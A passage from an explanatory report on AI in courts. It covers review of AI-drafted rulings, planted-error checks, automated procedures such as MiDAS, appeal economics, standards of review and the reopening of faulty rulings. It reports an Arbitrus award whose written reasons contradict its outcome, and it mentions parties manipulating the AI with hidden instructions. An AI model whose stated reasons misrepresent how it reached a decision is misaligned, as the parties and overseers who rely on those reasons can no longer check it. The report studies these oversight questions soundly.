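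The point about framing is sound, and it also applies to the parties' check. Each side will notice if the summary misstates its argument, but may be slower to see that the AI has treated a side issue as the central one. The ban on summaries is harder to defend. Judges already rely on clerks' memos and on lawyers' written outlines, which are far from neutral. A judge who uses a summary to find things in the file and then reads the important documents is still deciding. A ban would also take away a tool that could save judges time. Meliniotis compares hybrids with an ideal of careful human judgment, but many people with small claims currently get a rushed hearing after a long wait.

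His comparison with outside advice seems more useful. An adjudicator may not ask a friend for an opinion on a live case without telling the parties and letting them respond. If an AI system has proposed who should win and why, the parties have much the same interest in seeing the proposal. Showing it to them would let them challenge the reasoning that is likely to decide the case, though it would take more time.

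### Ways to check the checking

One safeguard is to have judges record a provisional view before they see the AI's draft. In the repair case, the judge would read the file, enter "driver owes 600 euros, wrong part fitted", and only then open the draft. This adds a minute for a careful judge, whose 94 minutes already include reading the file and deciding. A judge who skims would have to spend up to an hour more, or would make a meaningless entry such as "claim succeeds". The court should therefore ask for a short reason that refers to the evidence.

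*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea by giving 199 people AI advice on changing the ingredients of meals. Some participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They relied less on wrong advice than participants who were simply shown the AI's answer and an explanation. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and busy judges might dislike them too.

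In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied nineteen veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often afterwards, whether or not it was right. So a provisional view protects a judge's independence, but it can also lead the judge to reject correct advice. That risk may be acceptable in a disputed case that depends on evidence, but it is less so in a routine one where the AI is usually more accurate than the judge.

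Explaining the AI's recommendations might also help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people recruited online made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and explanations about fairness. As the title indicates, the explanations made decisions fairer. But the study was small, its participants were not parole officials, and making decisions fairer between groups is different from catching a mistake in a particular file.

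Courts could also test judges by planting errors. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many threats they miss. A court's software could occasionally give a judge a draft with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing document or a real precedent that doesn't apply. If the judge signed it, the software would block the ruling, reveal the flaw and supply the correct draft.

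If one in every 50 drafts contained a planted flaw, a judge who signs 200 drafts a year would see only four, too few to assess anyone fairly. Fifty such judges would see 200 between them, and if they caught 70%, the typical error in that estimate would be about 3 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a court to learn whether its review works at all. The planted flaws have to resemble the mistakes the AI makes, because a judge who spots every fake citation may still overlook missing evidence. No court appears to have tried this with rulings, and the software would have to be very reliable, since it would be a scandal if a planted error ended up in a real judgment.

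Courts could more easily publish how long judges spend on drafts and how often they change them. But if judges change the result in 2% of cases, the drafts may be excellent or the judges may not be checking them. Planted errors would help distinguish these explanations, because a court that rarely changes its drafts but catches most of the planted errors probably has good drafts. Review times can expose extreme cases, such as a 200-page file approved in three minutes. However, judges who know they are being measured can inflate these figures by leaving files open unread or changing a few words in every draft.

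Publishing such figures is also untested as a remedy for careless review. As Briggs explains, Brazil's national rules already require a court's internal system to record automatically that a judge used AI, although the judge may choose whether to mention it in the ruling. These records could also include when the judge first opened the evidence, the judge's provisional view and the changes to the draft. The parties would not need to see all of this in every case, and judges have good reasons to keep their deliberations private, but an appeal court could inspect the records when somebody raises a serious doubt.

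Such a record would also protect honest decision-makers. If Jeanniot had saved a dated draft of his award before he opened the AI tool, the Quebec court would have had direct evidence of who decided the case, instead of having to infer it from five false citations.

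## What happens when AI decides first and a human judge hears appeals?

When AI drafts decisions and a judge signs off on them, every case takes some of the judge's time. If AI decides first instead, judges spend time only on cases that the losing side appeals. This could save much more work, but the losing side has to find the AI's mistakes, because nobody else is checking.

Suppose an AI system orders the driver to pay 900 euros for the car repair. The driver's protection depends on rules the court set long before the dispute. The court might use the AI only if both sides agree, or in every small claim unless somebody objects. The driver might have two weeks or two months to appeal, and might have to pay a fee.

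The court must also decide whether the garage can collect the money during the appeal. If it can, a driver who is in the right may have to pay first and then recover the money from a garage that has since closed. But making the garage wait lets a driver with no case appeal just to put off paying.

The most important choice is what happens if the driver does nothing. A court can treat silence as acceptance or have a person look at the file anyway. Several existing procedures show the effects of these choices, although they run on fixed rules and involve no judgment about evidence or law.

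### Germany's order for payment

Germany has automated the collection of undisputed debts since 1982. A creditor tells the court who owes what, and the court orders the debtor to pay or object. *Widerspruch gegen einen Mahnbescheid einlegen*, a guide for debtors from the town of Sexau, warns that the court does not check whether the claim is correct.

The debtor has two weeks from delivery to pay or object, according to Bundesportal, the federal government's services website. Objecting is free, as FIM-Portal's *Widerspruch gegen einen Mahnbescheid einlegen* explains, and a form comes with the order. The debtor does not have to show that the order is wrong. An objection ends the procedure, and a creditor who still wants the money has to file an ordinary lawsuit.

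If the debtor stays silent, the creditor can ask for an enforcement order, which the court also issues without checking the claim, according to *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren*, a guide from the charity Caritas. The debtor then has two more weeks to object. An objection at this stage sends the case to a trial court, but the creditor can keep collecting in the meantime, as Service-Portal Berlin notes. A judge can suspend collection, though usually only if the debtor puts up security. If the debtor misses this deadline too, the creditor can enforce the order for 30 years, according to Freistaat Sachsen.

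Justizministerium NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026) counts 1,802,138 order-for-payment cases in North Rhine-Westphalia in 2025. People filed 211,809 ordinary civil cases in the state's local courts that year, according to the ministry's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Zivilprozesssachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026). In Hesse, order-for-payment cases rose by 43% in two years to 614,987, eight times the number of ordinary local civil cases (Hessisches Justizministerium, 2026).

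These figures do not include an objection rate, but they suggest it is fairly low. The Stuttgart court has handled about 30 million automated cases since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, according to Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024). So about a third of the cases ended without an enforcement order, including cases where the debtor paid or the creditor gave up as well as those where the debtor objected. In North Rhine-Westphalia, ordinary local cases would equal only 12% of the orders for payment even if every one of them had begun as such an order. That comparison is rough because larger claims go to other courts, but most orders clearly never reach a judge.

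A low objection rate does not show that the orders are right. Most debtors who don't object probably owe the money, but some will have ignored a frightening letter or not understood it. The creditors, by contrast, know the system well. Private individuals filed only about 15,000 of the 337,000 applications in Baden-Württemberg in 2023, and businesses, lawyers, debt collectors and public bodies filed the rest.

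An LLM could improve on this procedure by reading the contract and invoices and detecting when a debt is too old or the interest too high, even if the debtor never replies. That would partly address the complaint of the Estonian judges who stopped processing payday loan claims, though creditors would have to start filing evidence.

Having AI decide first would not make the process much faster. Stuttgart takes 42 days on average from the application to the enforcement order, and a good part of that is the two weeks the debtor has to object. It would not necessarily save staff either. Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren* (2026), an audit of Bavaria's central court for these orders, found that the court had far too many staff for a highly automated process with a shrinking number of applications. It also found that the data centre's cost per application had almost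 tripled between 2004 and 2020.

The order for payment would be little use to the garage, because the driver has already said that the repair failed and Bundesportal advises creditors who expect an objection to sue straight away. The German system sorts debts by whether anybody disputes them, while an AI that decides cases first would have to rule on the disputes.

### A conviction without a magistrate

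In England and Wales, the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* created automatic online conviction for minor offences that cannot lead to prison. The procedure requires the consent of the accused, who receives an offer online and can accept it by pleading guilty and agreeing to a fixed penalty. The system then records a conviction, and the offender has 28 days to pay. If the accused ignores the offer, a human has to decide the case, either at a hearing or from the documents alone.

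Someone who accepts the offer and regrets it cannot make an ordinary appeal to the Crown Court against the conviction, but magistrates can cancel a conviction that seems unjust. A single magistrate can cancel it, but one who wants to refuse to do so must pass the case to a larger panel and give both sides a chance to attend. Courts could use the same approach for AI rulings, so that one judge could quickly undo an obvious mistake and a losing party whose challenge looked weak would still get a proper hearing.

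Nobody can use the procedure yet. The relevant section of the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* has been in force since 7 November 2023, but it covers only offences that the government names in regulations. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (2024) proposed three: failing to show a ticket on a train, failing to show one on a tram, and fishing without a rod licence. The government withdrew the draft regulations on 23 January 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023), and Parliament lists no replacement.

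The design has a weakness that would matter for AI rulings too. In its *Briefing on the criminal justice aspects of the Judicial Review Courts Bill* (2021), the campaign group Transform Justice doubted that defendants would know enough law to make an informed choice. A passenger whose phone died before the inspector arrived might plead guilty to get the matter over with, not realising that a magistrate might have been lenient. The ministry planned a short cooling-off period for people who change their minds, but this wouldn't help those who never find out that they had a better option.

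### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. One of its methods spread a worker's wages evenly over three months, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been working while claiming. Claimants who did not respond to the agency could be found to have committed fraud.

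When the records didn't match, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire with a deadline of about ten days. If the person didn't answer, or if the answer fitted the software's rules for fraud, MiDAS issued a fraud finding without any human involvement. The person had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

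The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review, finished in 2017, covered 40,195 automatic findings and put the error rate at 85%. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were also wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

People had 30 days to appeal, but many did not know there was anything to appeal. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that the agency had sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. The questions also did not explain why the system had flagged a person's claim. Some people learned of the finding only when the state seized their tax refunds, long after the deadline.

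Silence is weak evidence of fraud, though MiDAS treated it as a reason to convict. When a debtor ignores a German court's letter, there is often no defence, because someone who owes the money has little reason to answer. But an innocent person accused of fraud, with thousands of dollars at stake, would almost always answer, so silence more likely means that the person never saw the accusation.

A more accurate system would have harmed fewer people, but it would still have needed a reliable way to reach them. A court that lets AI rulings become final should at least confirm that the loser received the ruling, and should accept a late appeal from anyone who didn't. It should also be suspicious when very few people respond. If 70% of drivers never answer, for example, it should telephone some of them before treating their silence as agreement.

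### Which losers appeal?

Even people who know they have lost may choose not to appeal. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that appeals can correct mistakes cheaply because losers often know when a court has got their case wrong. If mainly those losers appeal, the state doesn't have to recheck every ruling.

Let *q* be the loser's chance of winning the appeal, *S* the amount at stake and *k* the cost of appealing, including the loser's time. A loser appeals when

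*q*·*S* > *k*.

Suppose a party who wrongly lost before the AI has a 90% chance of winning on appeal, and a party who rightly lost has a 10% chance. The real chances would depend partly on whether the appeal judge considers the case afresh or defers to the AI.

| Stake | Cost of appealing | Wronged loser | Rightly beaten loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €150 | Appeals (900 > 150) | Gives up (100 < 150) |
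| €150 | €150 | Gives up (135 < 150) | Gives up (15 < 150) |
| €1,000 | €50 | Appeals (900 > 50) | Appeals (100 > 50) |
| €150 | €50 | Appeals (135 > 50) | Gives up (15 < 50) |

If an appeal costs 150 euros and the stake is between about 167 and 1,500 euros, people who wrongly lost will appeal and people who rightly lost will not. Nobody appeals when the stake is smaller, so every mistake stands. If it is larger, every loser appeals, and the court must also hear all the hopeless cases.

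AI tools that write appeals could cut the cost to 50 euros, which would move the range down to between about 56 and 500 euros. People with very small claims would gain because they could afford to challenge a mistake. But the 900-euro repair dispute would now fall above the range, and a driver who deserved to lose could expect to gain 90 euros on average from an appeal that cost 50.

Cheap appeals could swamp the human judges. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 rulings with 1,000 euros at stake in each, and 100 of them are wrong. Suppose also that the judges decide nine in ten appeals correctly. Appealing a correct ruling then wins back 100 euros on average, so if an appeal costs 150 euros, only the 100 people who wrongly lost will appeal, and the judges will correct 90 of the mistakes. If an appeal costs 50 euros, all 1,000 losers will appeal. The judges will still correct 90 mistakes, but they will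 also overturn 90 of the 900 correct rulings. That leaves 100 wrong results, as many as if nobody had appealed.

The free AI tools that Briggs expects to bring a flood of small claims could also bring many more appeals. A court could respond by charging a fee for appeals and refunding it to anyone who wins. Suppose the fee is 50 euros and the other costs are also 50. A wronged loser, who gets the fee back nine times in ten, expects to pay 55 euros, while a rightly beaten loser, who gets it back one time in ten, expects to pay 95. At stakes between about 61 and 950 euros, which include the repair case, an appeal would then be worthwhile only for the wronged loser. The court would have to waive the fee for people who can't afford to pay it up front.

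Suspending payment during the appeal weakens the separation. If the driver who rightly lost can keep the 900 euros for another six months and would otherwise have to borrow at 10% a year, the delay is worth 45 euros, nearly enough to offset the fee.

Shavell's formula also assumes that losers can judge their chances. An LLM's wrong ruling may be so fluent that the driver sees only a 15% chance of winning an appeal. The expected gain then looks like 135 euros, less than the 150-euro cost, so the driver gives up. A chatbot that flatters its user could instead encourage a driver with no case to appeal. Courts could help by having the AI state clearly which fact or rule decided the case, since the driver is more likely to spot a mistake in "you accepted the repair on 3 May" than in a vague paragraph about the balance of the evidence.

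One side can also have more at stake than the other. If the AI wrongly treats driving away as acceptance of a repair, each driver loses 900 euros once. If it makes the opposite mistake, a chain of garages might lose thousands of similar cases, so the chain would pay a good lawyer to get the first decision overturned. Appeals would therefore tend to correct mistakes that hurt big companies sooner than mistakes that hurt their customers.

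MiDAS shows that the formula doesn't work for people who don't know they have lost. A person wrongly ordered to repay $2,000 plus a fourfold penalty had $10,000 at stake and, if the agency's later review is a guide, an excellent chance of winning. The expected gain was thousands of dollars, far above any plausible cost of appealing, so the formula predicts that nearly everyone in that position would appeal, but that assumes they knew about the decision.

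### Vos and machine rulings by consent

As Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026) told Scottish judges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that machines would be able to decide many routine cases as reliably as people. Courts would at first use them only when both sides agreed, but he expected agreement to become automatic as people saw how much time and money the machines saved. His example was injury compensation, where the sum largely follows from earlier awards.

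He wants human judges to keep the final appeals about people's basic legal rights. He argues that a government department may use AI to calculate a pension, but a court is the last chance to challenge that calculation. In his view, people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open" and after Parliament has changed the law. He also thinks people need much longer to accept a ruling than a machine needs to produce one, so lawyers and judges will still have to help them.

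Vos's approach has an advantage over draft and sign-off. Legal Futures' *Vos* reports his warning, in a Sydney lecture, that a judge given 1,000 machine decisions to sign off will end up approving them because of time pressure. When a machine rules and the loser can appeal to a human, the loser at least knows that no judge has looked at the case, and the appeal judge starts with somebody's objection to the ruling.

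The prediction about consent is less convincing. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator started slowly, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Companies can put consent into their standard contracts, but then many customers will agree without noticing. It will be hard for consent to be both informed and almost universal.

In another speech, *AI in Arbitration*, Vos (2026) pointed out that some 60 million people a year let eBay settle their disputes within 24 hours, and doubted that humans make those decisions. This shows that people will put up with a quick ruling on a small purchase, but not that they prefer one to a judge, because few of them would have gone to court over a purchase that small.

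It also matters which appeal the human hears. In the same speech, Vos asked whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case, but did not answer. If a machine also heard the first appeal and a human heard only the final one, the driver would have to get permission and pay for two appeals before a human considered a dispute over 900 euros. For small claims, the right to a human judge will mean very little unless a human hears the first appeal.

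### Briggs and small disputes

Briggs guesses that people would accept a machine for a dispute over a kettle, but not where their liberty, home or children are at stake. He bases this on conversations he had while reviewing the civil courts ten years ago. He thinks people would also want a human if they could be bankrupted, and expects the line between the two kinds of case to move over time. One reason he gives for wanting a human is that judges can show mercy. The experiments with GPT-4o support this, since the model resisted attempts to make it lenient towards a sympathetic defendant.

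The survey by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia gives little support to his guess, since the fairness gap was about the same for the camera dispute as for the manslaughter sentence. But someone who rates a machine slightly less fair in both cases might still accept it for the camera dispute because it would rule by the next day.

A stronger argument for starting with small disputes is that a mistake does less harm. But under Shavell's formula, a right to appeal also does the least in these disputes. If 150 euros are at stake and an appeal costs the same, a court could promise everyone a human judge and never have to provide one. A court that handed small claims to AI would therefore need other ways of finding mistakes, such as having judges rehear a random sample of cases that nobody appealed.

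The amount in dispute is also a poor guide to how much losing would harm someone. Losing 900 euros would merely annoy some drivers but leave others unable to pay next month's rent. Germany's order for payment has no upper limit on the claim, as the European e-Justice Portal explains, and relies on the debtor to object. A court using AI could both set a low limit and let either side ask for a judge, free of charge, if losing would put their home or livelihood at risk.

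### Selling arbitration without a human

Some companies want to remove the human stage altogether. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) promote Arbitrus, an AI system for private arbitration, in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*. They say it does as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Gandall and McLaren run the company that owns Arbitrus.

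They have a reasonable argument about bias. A company that often goes to arbitration can bring an arbitrator a lot of work, which gives the arbitrator a reason to keep it happy. Software has no income to protect, and the three say that anyone who rigged it would leave a trail in the code. But the firm that sells the software wants repeat customers just as much as an arbitrator does. And a lawyer can't find an LLM's bias by reading the code, because the model's preferences lie in billions of learned numbers.

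A test of Arbitrus on 100 invented disputes reportedly found no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and two citations to sources that did not support the point cited. These figures do not measure whether the right side won. In one sample award, Emily Carter loses a claim against her health insurer because she supposedly failed to fix her application "despite multiple requests". The analysis that follows describes only one request, which she answered within three days, and says the insurer then stopped responding. It concludes that the refusal to pay "may not be entirely justified", which is close to the opposite of the ruling.

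The system's design may explain the contradiction. According to a footnote, separate machine-learning models choose the winner, so the LLM's written reasons need not match the result. That is a serious flaw in a system without an appeal, because a loser would use the reasons to decide whether something had gone wrong.

The savings are doubtful too, at least for smaller disputes. In a footnote elsewhere, Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 for a dispute worth less than $75,000, which is barely more than their flat price. They also say there that Arbitrus could do it for half, but either price is far too high for a 900-euro repair bill. Arbitrus also still relies on a "final human reviewer" to help stop parties from manipulating the AI with hidden instructions.

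Vos is not very worried about machine arbitration between parties who choose it, but he thinks the bigger question is what happens when it goes wrong. In England, a loser could challenge the award for serious irregularity or as contrary to public policy, but a court would not normally overturn it just because the arbitrator misjudged the evidence. Human arbitration carries the same risk, and two companies with good lawyers may sensibly accept it to save money. A customer like Carter has not made that choice. She might find the arbitration clause only after the insurer refuses to pay, and she would have no judge to show the contradiction to.

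## Should the appeal judge start afresh or defer to the machine?

Suppose the AI finds that the repair was sound and an unrelated fault caused the trouble, so the driver owes 900 euros. The driver appeals to a human judge, who reads the same file and thinks it slightly more likely that the garage fitted the wrong part. The outcome then depends on the standard of review, which is how wrong a ruling must be before an appeal court will change it.

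In de novo review, the judge decides the case afresh and gives the first ruling no weight, so the driver wins. In deferential review, the first ruling stands unless it contains an error of a specified kind or gravity. The Georgetown Law Writing Center's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) explains the versions US courts use. For findings of fact, the usual test is clear error, which requires a "definite and firm conviction" that the finding is mistaken. A judge who leans only slightly towards the driver does not have that conviction, so the driver loses.

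For choices that the law leaves open, such as whether to accept late evidence, the test is abuse of discretion, which appeal courts rarely find. Neither test requires the appeal judge to defer on questions of law, so if the AI wrongly held that driving the car away counts as accepting the repair, the judge would correct the mistake.

Whether an appeal court starts afresh or defers to the trial judge can change the outcome of a case. In 1975 Bessemer City, North Carolina, hired a 24-year-old man with a degree in physical education as its recreation director, instead of a 39-year-old woman who had worked as a teacher. The trial judge found that she was better qualified and had lost the job because of her sex. An appeal court weighed the evidence afresh, decided that the job was mainly about athletics, and reversed the decision. Justice White (1985), in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, wrote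 for the Supreme Court that both readings of the evidence were plausible, so the trial judge's had to stand. The woman kept her award of about $30,000 in back pay.

### Do the reasons for deference apply to an AI?

White gave several reasons for deferring to trial judges. The most familiar is that they see the witnesses and hear their tone of voice. An AI that read only documents has no such advantage over an appeal judge with the same documents, and an appeal judge who telephones the driver has more information than the AI had. White also extended deference to findings based only on documents, but Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, refused to join that part of the opinion.

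Appeal courts also defer because trial judges become experts at finding facts. An AI may have a kind of expertise too, since GPT-5 made no errors in Posner and Saran's car accident experiment. But that experiment tested a question of law on settled facts. The strongest evidence that AI is good at judging therefore concerns questions of law, on which appeal courts normally don't defer because their job is to settle the law for later cases.

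White also thought that repeating the trial judge's work would add little accuracy and take a great deal of judges' time. His argument assumes that a judge has already done the work. After an AI ruling, the appeal judge may be the first judge to read the file, and the court has already saved a judge's time on every ruling that nobody appealed.

Finally, the parties have already put their effort into persuading the trial judge, and the trial should be the "main event" and not a "tryout on the road". This argument for deference is weak when a driver has only typed two confused lines into a form. It is stronger when two companies with lawyers have argued at length before the AI, because they might hold back evidence if they knew a judge would start afresh. A court could deal with that by limiting new evidence on appeal.

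Awkwardly, the reasoning in *Anderson* could also make an AI draft that a judge skimmed and signed harder to overturn than a ruling the court openly left to a machine. The trial judge in that case had asked the winning side's lawyer to write detailed findings. White disliked the practice, but held that findings a judge adopts are the court's own and get the usual deference, even if the judge copies them word for word.

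### How sure should the judge be?

Even without any legal tradition of deference, an accurate AI's ruling is evidence about who should win. Suppose the driver and the garage are equally likely to be right before anyone reads the file. Let *a* be the share of the AI's rulings that are correct, and *p* the probability, on the judge's own reading, that the driver should win. If the AI ruled for the garage, and its mistakes are independent of the judge's, the odds that the driver should win are

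*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) / *a*.

The judge should overturn the ruling when the odds that it is wrong are above 1. This is the case when *p*, how sure the judge is that the ruling is wrong, is greater than *a*, how often the AI is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the judge should be more than 90% sure before overturning its ruling, which is close to the clear error test.

But appealed rulings are not a random sample. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 rulings and gets 100 wrong. Appeals come from 80 of the 100 people who wrongly lost and 80 of the 900 who rightly lost, so half of the appealed rulings are wrong. For these cases *a* is 50%, and the judge should follow their own reading.

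*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a middle course for US government agencies that use AI. Courts would defer more to decisions from systems that an agency has audited and documented, and review other decisions more closely. An audit could supply a figure for *a*, but it would have to measure appealed cases separately. In the example above, an audit of all the rulings would report 90% accuracy, even though only half of the appealed rulings are right.

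Deference also has a drawback that can't be seen in any single appeal. One model might side with the garage in every close case, where human judges would divide. Each ruling would be plausible, so all of them would stand under the clear error test. For an AI that read only documents, de novo review of both facts and law seems the better default, with deference reserved for minor procedural choices.

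### The magistrate judge model

US federal courts already have a system in which one judge recommends a decision and another reviews it. Under *Title 28* of the U.S. Code, a district judge can ask a magistrate judge, a more junior judicial officer, to hold hearings and recommend how to decide an important motion, such as a request to dismiss the case. The parties have 14 days to object. The district judge must then make a "de novo determination" of the parts they objected to, which means deciding them afresh, and may accept, reject or change the recommendation, take more evidence or send the matter back. The magistrate judge decides lesser pretrial matters, and the district judge can reconsider those orders if they are clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

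U.S. Courts' *Table M-4B* (2025) counts 43,740 such recommendations in the year to September 2025. About 45% concerned prisoners' petitions, and many prisoners have no lawyer to write an objection. In criminal cases, a party who doesn't object in time gives up the right to review under the U.S. Code's *18 USC Appendix Rule 59*.

Where the parties can afford to object, the system may save little time. A Delaware judge complained that referring major motions to a magistrate judge "inevitably results in objections". IP/DE's *another bite at the apple* (2022), a post on a Delaware litigation blog, counted 56 decisions on objections in patent cases in 2021. Only eight objections succeeded, and the success rate was about the same under de novo review as under clear error. The count gives no sign that de novo review was much tougher in practice, though the sample is tiny and the two standards apply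 to different kinds of motion.

### How much must the judge hear again?

The leading case on this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Raddatz* (1980). Raddatz, who faced a firearms charge, wanted the court to exclude statements he had made to federal agents. He testified that they had promised to have the charge dismissed if he cooperated, and the agents denied it. A magistrate judge heard the testimony and believed the agents. The district judge read the transcript, heard the lawyers' arguments and agreed, without hearing the witnesses.

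The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the statute required the district judge to make a fresh determination but not to rehear the witnesses. The judge could give the magistrate's recommendation whatever weight it deserved. The Court reasoned that rehearing witnesses every time somebody objected would defeat Congress's aim of relieving crowded courts. Justice Stewart dissented, arguing that the transcript contained two plausible stories and no basis for choosing between them. In his view, a judge who accepted the magistrate's choice without seeing the witnesses was therefore giving it "special weight", which de novo review forbids.

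The majority left open whether a judge may *reject* a magistrate's view of a witness without hearing the witness. Judge Bea, writing for a federal appeal court in 2012, said most such courts require a new hearing before a judge departs from findings that favoured the defendant.

*Raddatz* gives little support for reviewing an AI's ruling from the file alone. Justice Blackmun, who voted with the majority, stressed that a neutral decision-maker had already seen and heard the witnesses, and that the district judge was an extra check. If an AI reads the file and a judge then reads the same file, nobody has heard the driver. When the driver and the garage disagree about what happened and the documents don't settle it, the appeal judge should talk to both of them. In a 900-euro dispute, that might mean a 20-minute call.

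### Schwartz's agentic referee

In *The agentic referee*, Karin Schwartz (2026), a California judge, proposes something close to the magistrate model with an AI in the junior role. Schwartz's example is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side demands documents and answers from the other. In Schwartz's former department, the first free date for a motion hearing was more than four months away. Under the proposal, both sides could agree to send a discovery dispute to an AI, which would read the same papers as the judge and propose a ruling with reasons. Either side could object to any part, and a judge would decide those parts independently.

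A single discovery motion can involve hundreds of separate requests, of which the judge might have to decide only a handful. Discovery is a sensible place to start, because these disputes depend mostly on papers and seldom on whom to believe. Schwartz would let only human judges impose the harshest penalties, such as ending a case because one side broke the rules.

Unlike the magistrate model, the proposal requires consent, and Schwartz limits it to parties with lawyers of roughly equal ability. The limit matters because the parties do most of the checking. Schwartz concedes that much of the benefit would disappear if the judge had to verify the whole proposed decision before the parties saw it. The driver and the garage would not qualify unless both had lawyers, so the design would do little for small claims, where people most need a cheap ruling.

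### Can a judge ignore a ruling they have read?

A judge who must decide afresh has usually read the first ruling, and their own answer may drift towards it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona quotes an appeal court's rule that the judge must consider the evidence itself, not just the magistrate's report. But it also quotes a defence of judges who adopt a report they agree with, on the grounds that this spares everyone "another round of paper".

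Two studies suggest that who decides first can affect the outcome even when a district judge makes the final decision. *The Shadow Judiciary* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2020) examined employment cases in one Georgia district and found that a magistrate judge's involvement affected the outcome. *The Emerging Authority of Magistrate Judges within US District Courts* (Boyd, George and Yoon, 2022) used data from many districts and also found effects on who won. Neither study isolates the effect of district judges anchoring on a magistrate judge's view, because district judges choose some of the cases they refer, and in others the parties let the magistrate judge decide outright.

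Experiments with AI advice provide more direct evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from tissue images alone, then another with an AI's suggestion. In their final answers, they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate, whether or not that made them more accurate, and time pressure strengthened the effect. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews swayed shoppers more when they came before the reviews than after. Shoppers aren't judges, but the result is a reason for an appeal judge to read the case file before the AI's ruling.

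A court could go further and hold a blind rehearing, in which the judge never sees the AI's ruling. A judge who knows that the driver appealed also knows that the driver lost, so the court would have to hide who appealed, have both sides restate their case, and mix in some cases where nobody challenged the ruling. By the earlier figures for the repair case, a blind rehearing would take the full 120 minutes of reading, deciding and writing.

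Reviewing the AI's reasons is quicker. The judge reads the ruling and the driver's objections, checks the documents they concern and writes a short decision, which might take an hour. A court in Riverside, California, already does something similar with human drafts. It sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal and hears their arguments against it a month or two later (Ehrlich, 2026, *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*). Ehrlich, who argues appeals there, likes knowing what the court thinks, and imagines judges asking lawyers what an AI's draft got wrong. The drawback is that everyone argues within the draft's framework.

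Reasons can also make a reviewer more accurate. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check cases in which the defendant had never responded. On the legal requirements that took the most searching through documents, AI recommendations with citations cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. However, the students were checking set requirements and didn't have to choose between two people's conflicting accounts.

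In appeals about disputed facts, the judge could decide the case before reading the AI's ruling, much like forming the provisional view suggested for drafts. Reading the ruling afterwards adds perhaps ten minutes to a blind rehearing, and it shows why the AI went wrong. A blind rehearing alone can change the result but doesn't reveal the reason for the error, which may matter to thousands of other people.

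### Reopening every ruling with the same fault

If one model has decided every repair dispute in the country, a single successful appeal puts every ruling with the same reasoning in doubt.

To find those rulings, the court needs to have saved the model version, instructions, documents and reasons for each one. The appeal judge would describe the fault precisely, and staff or software would search for rulings that relied on it. Running the old files through a corrected model would also help, but a changed result doesn't prove that the fault caused it. When Posner and Saran later repeated their war crimes experiment with GPT-4o, using the same random seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions changed. The court would therefore have to run each file several times with and without the correction.

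Suppose 300 of 10,000 rulings share the same fault, and a search flags 400 rulings, 270 of which have it. Rehearing the 400 at two hours each would take judges 800 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for all 10,000. The 30 faulty rulings that the search missed are hard to find, since a random check of 1,000 unflagged rulings would turn up only about three. Michigan's review of its automated fraud findings shows that a search on this scale is possible, but such a search is much less useful once the losers have paid.

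A mass reopening helps people who could not afford to appeal or didn't realise they should. It also undermines finality, the principle that a dispute ends at some point and the winner can rely on the result. Courts usually leave final judgments alone even when a later case shows that an earlier court misread the law. The case for reopening AI rulings is stronger, because the court itself supplied the faulty system and can identify most of the people harmed by it. But the garage did nothing wrong either, and may have spent the 900 euros two years ago.

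A reasonable compromise would be to immediately stop collecting unpaid sums, tell both sides, and automatically rehear cases decided within the past year. For older cases, the court could compensate the people who wrongly lost without taking money back from the winners, although money would not be enough for a family that had lost its home. If each of the 300 faulty rulings cost somebody 900 euros, compensation would total 270,000 euros, or 27 euros for each of the 10,000 cases, which a court could add to its filing fee.

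Big companies would also have a reason to keep the fault hidden. A chain of garages that has won thousands of cases because of it would be willing to pay one driver 900 euros to drop an appeal. The court should therefore be able to keep investigating a suspected fault after the parties have settled.

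## What happens when AI gives a second opinion on a human ruling?

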